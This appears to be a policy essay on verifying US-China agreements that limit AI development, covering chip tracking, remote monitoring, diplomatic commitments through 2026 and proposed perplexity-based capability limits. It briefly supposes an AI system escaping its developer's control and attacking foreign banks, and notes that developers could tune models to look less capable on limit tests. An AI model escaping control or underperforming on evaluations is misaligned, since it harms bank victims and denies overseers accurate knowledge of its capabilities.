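The danger of such a war gives both governments a reason to agree on limits to their AI programmes, but neither would rely on a promise it could not check. Suppose they agreed not to train any model with more than a set amount of computation. To check compliance, each government would have to find out how many AI chips the other had, where they were, what they were being used for and whether any secret data centres existed.

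In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart survey ways to verify such agreements. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, if they badly wanted to and let inspectors in. In 2024, most of the technical methods that would make inspections less intrusive still needed years of development.

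### Counting the chips

Published estimates of China's computing power differ by millions of H100-equivalents, and an agreement would need much better figures. During training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. If an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the level above which the Biden administration told American companies to report them, a cheater would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days to exceed the limit.

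If China had 6 million H100-equivalents and inspectors missed 1 per cent of them, the missing 60,000 could train a model with twice the permitted computation. China would have more reason to worry about missed chips, because 1 per cent of an American stock of 43 million could train a model with 15 times the permitted computation. A higher limit would be easier to check but would allow more powerful models. The limit would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If they halved the computation needed every year, after three years a fixed limit would allow models that today require eight times that limit.

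Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so their records would show roughly how many exist. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody moved them. Governments could begin immediately because the plan needs no new technology.

Inspectors would still miss chips that are no longer in the records, including those already smuggled into China. To count Huawei's chips, they would need access to SMIC's factories, and Beijing might fear that Washington would use what the inspectors learned to tighten export controls. A rival's armed forces could also use a complete list of data centres to choose targets.

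Both countries already admit international chemical-weapons inspectors to industrial plants. But China has never let another government inspect its nuclear arsenal, and most American data centres belong to companies with trade secrets to protect.

### Checking from a distance

Chips could instead report their own locations. Servers in known places would send a chip a coded request and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be much more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow connection could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but could hardly make it seem nearer.

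Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device at the approved site and use the chip elsewhere, so Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering first. Beijing might also suspect that the feature was meant for spying. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip.

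Governments can already look for undeclared data centres by satellite without anyone's consent. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if China divided them among 20 sites, each would draw 7 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary commercial data centre. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so monitors might have to watch even fairly small sites.

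### Checking what the chips are doing

A satellite image or an electricity bill can suggest how many chips a building holds, but neither reliably shows whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could tell the difference from power use if a government was trying to deceive them. Monitors might be able to if they could first examine some of the code and record how much power different tasks used.

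Operators could keep a log of everything their chips did. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 7 million of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for only about 3 × 10²³ operations, far too few for a forbidden run. To check the log, inspectors could repeat a random sample of the recorded jobs. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would need to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the work, and nobody has built one.

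Limiting the connections between chips would reveal fewer secrets. In training, groups of chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set can take up two terabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a thousand-word answer to a customer. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. The group could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. Inspectors might have to lower the permitted speed, because cheaters would try to compress the corrections.

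A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to record samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it can contact. The casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no engineering. An employee may know about a secret project that no satellite could find. These measures would probably work better in the United States than in China, where someone who told foreign inspectors about a state programme could be charged with espionage.

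### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have not agreed to any of these checks. Some of the commitments below appear in both governments' statements, and others come only from American officials.

| Commitment | Who announced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments | Any way to check it |
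| An official dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Both governments | Published results |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments | Staff, and rules on what to report |
| Human involvement in military decisions made by AI (November 2026) | American officials | A published text |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | President Trump | Any detail |

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required little of them, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. Their officials had met once in Geneva that May to discuss AI, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

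Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said he and Xi had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. However, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's account of the meeting mentioned technology competition. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

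Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again by November and to set up the incident channel. The American list of results, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), describe these commitments in nearly identical words. China's ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

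The two governments did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's ministry kept writing "AI" and would say only that it "respects the US side's wording".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

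Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. China's official account also includes Xi's general appeal to keep AI under human control, but no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

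Even a written version would be hard to check. Inspectors could not tell whether an officer had studied a target for an hour or approved a computer's choice in two seconds. The two countries could also disagree about what "major" means, since a cyberattack or a single drone strike might not count.

Trump's remarks were mixed. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might restrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and then announced the joint guardrails. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). A leader who believes that will be reluctant to accept any limit that would make his country lose its lead.

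The record of similar promises is mixed. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama promised that their governments would not steal business secrets by hacking. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, though the decline had begun before the promise. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the agreement. Hotlines have not always worked either. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

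The incident channel is still worth having, for the same reason as Graylin's hotlines. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign banks, the developer's government would have a selfish reason to warn the victim promptly. By contrast, a government could gain by secretly breaking a limit on training.

### Unofficial talks among scientists

Scientists and former officials from both countries have discussed more ambitious limits. In March 2024, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing, Western and Chinese researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019.

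The participants cannot commit their governments. Chinese participants usually need official approval to attend, so what they agree to may give Americans some idea of what Beijing would tolerate, but not of what it would sign.

Scientists may be more useful in testing verification methods. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, while their governments disagreed about whether a test ban could be checked. The experiment showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its territory. American and Chinese engineers could test limits on chip connections in a small data centre without revealing anything about a leading model.

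### Whether pressure or relief should come first

Bessent treats safety talks and competition over chips as separate. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its new rule on overseas data centres. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said chip limits would stay and that the government had curtailed remote access. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

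Those who want to keep the controls until China accepts limits can argue that the controls make an agreement easier to verify, as well as giving the United States leverage. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement. They add that, for a time, strong controls and good protection against theft might let Washington govern the most advanced AI through domestic law alone. But domestic law would not be enough if China could build such AI itself, and its models are now only months behind. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to buy from smugglers and from Huawei, whose chips are the hardest for foreigners to count.

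Chinese leaders may not see US pressure as leverage, either. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more controls and thought these would only speed up China's self-sufficiency. Some of this is propaganda, but leaders who half believe it will not concede much to have the controls lifted.

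Others want Washington to move first. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), said the United States must take concrete steps to undo the friction it had introduced. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made the milder suggestion that the governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. Separate meetings might keep a dispute over chips from ending the AI talks, but they would also take away Washington's strongest leverage in negotiating inspections.

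The two governments could trade concessions in small steps instead of choosing between these orders. If each wanted concessions worth 10 from the other, whichever went first in a single exchange would risk losing all 10. With five equal steps, it would risk only 2 at a time and could stop as soon as the other side failed to respond. The truce over minerals already works somewhat like this, since China extends its suspensions for only a few months at a time.

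This method works best with concessions that a government can take back. Beijing can stop issuing mineral licences or expel inspectors within a day, whereas chips that Washington had allowed China to buy would keep working for years. Rented chips would suit an exchange better. For example, Chinese labs could use an agreed amount of computing power at a data centre in Malaysia, where inspectors would monitor the site and the operator could cut off access if China broke the agreement. Washington could license these rentals as a concession, though Beijing would get less independence than it wants.

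### What each side could offer

Washington could also promise a pause in new controls, or let Dutch and Japanese companies keep servicing older machines in Chinese factories. Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would be a modest offer if Huawei's chips had improved by then. Assurances about Taiwan might matter more to Beijing. According to the Chinese account, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. But a firmer promise would alarm Taiwan and many members of Congress.

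China could offer longer mineral licences, action against smuggling and distillation, and fewer releases of model weights that help people launch cyberattacks. Washington would most need access to Huawei's production records and China's largest data centres. But Beijing would reveal a weakness if the records showed that China was further behind than it appeared, and Washington might respond with new controls if they showed the opposite.

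Either government could also change its mind. A U.S. president can abandon a predecessor's informal agreement as easily as an export rule. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, a president will also be unable at first to offer China Blackwell-class chips. Xi faces fewer such obstacles, but Chinese courts and newspapers could not expose him if he broke his word. Each country would therefore depend on inspectors or its own spies for information that it might otherwise get from public sources in the other.

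### Limits on what AI can do

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

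They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, its perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N))^(1/*N*).

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, the lowest possible score, so a limit would set a minimum allowed score.

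Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success. A model can become much better at writing software this way without getting any better at predicting ordinary text.

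Kaplan's objections apply even more strongly to an agreement between states. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want them to look less capable than they are. A developer could change a model's probabilities so that its perplexity rose while its preferred answers stayed the same. Choosing the test text would also be a problem. OpenAI's published record uses its private code, which it would be unlikely to give to Chinese inspectors, and developers could tune a model to any public text, as they can to public benchmarks.

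Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the real model. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected area inside a chip that runs only code both parties have approved, without revealing either party's secrets to the other. Nvidia's chips already have a version of this, but it may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Even a perfect test would not detect a second, hidden model, so the two governments would still have to count chips.

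A common limit would also affect the two countries differently. China could keep advancing until it reached the limit, while the United States would have to stop there and wait, losing its lead in models. The United States would still have far more chips to run them on. The chance to catch up might make a limit attractive to China, but Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead". The United States might accept a limit only if it came to fear the next generation of models more than it feared China catching up.

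The governments could use such measurements more modestly. In the exchanges on testing that Bessent expects, they could agree on a list of dangerous skills, such as finding security flaws without help, and notify each other when a model from either country acquired one. A faulty test would then lead to an unnecessary meeting rather than an accusation of cheating.
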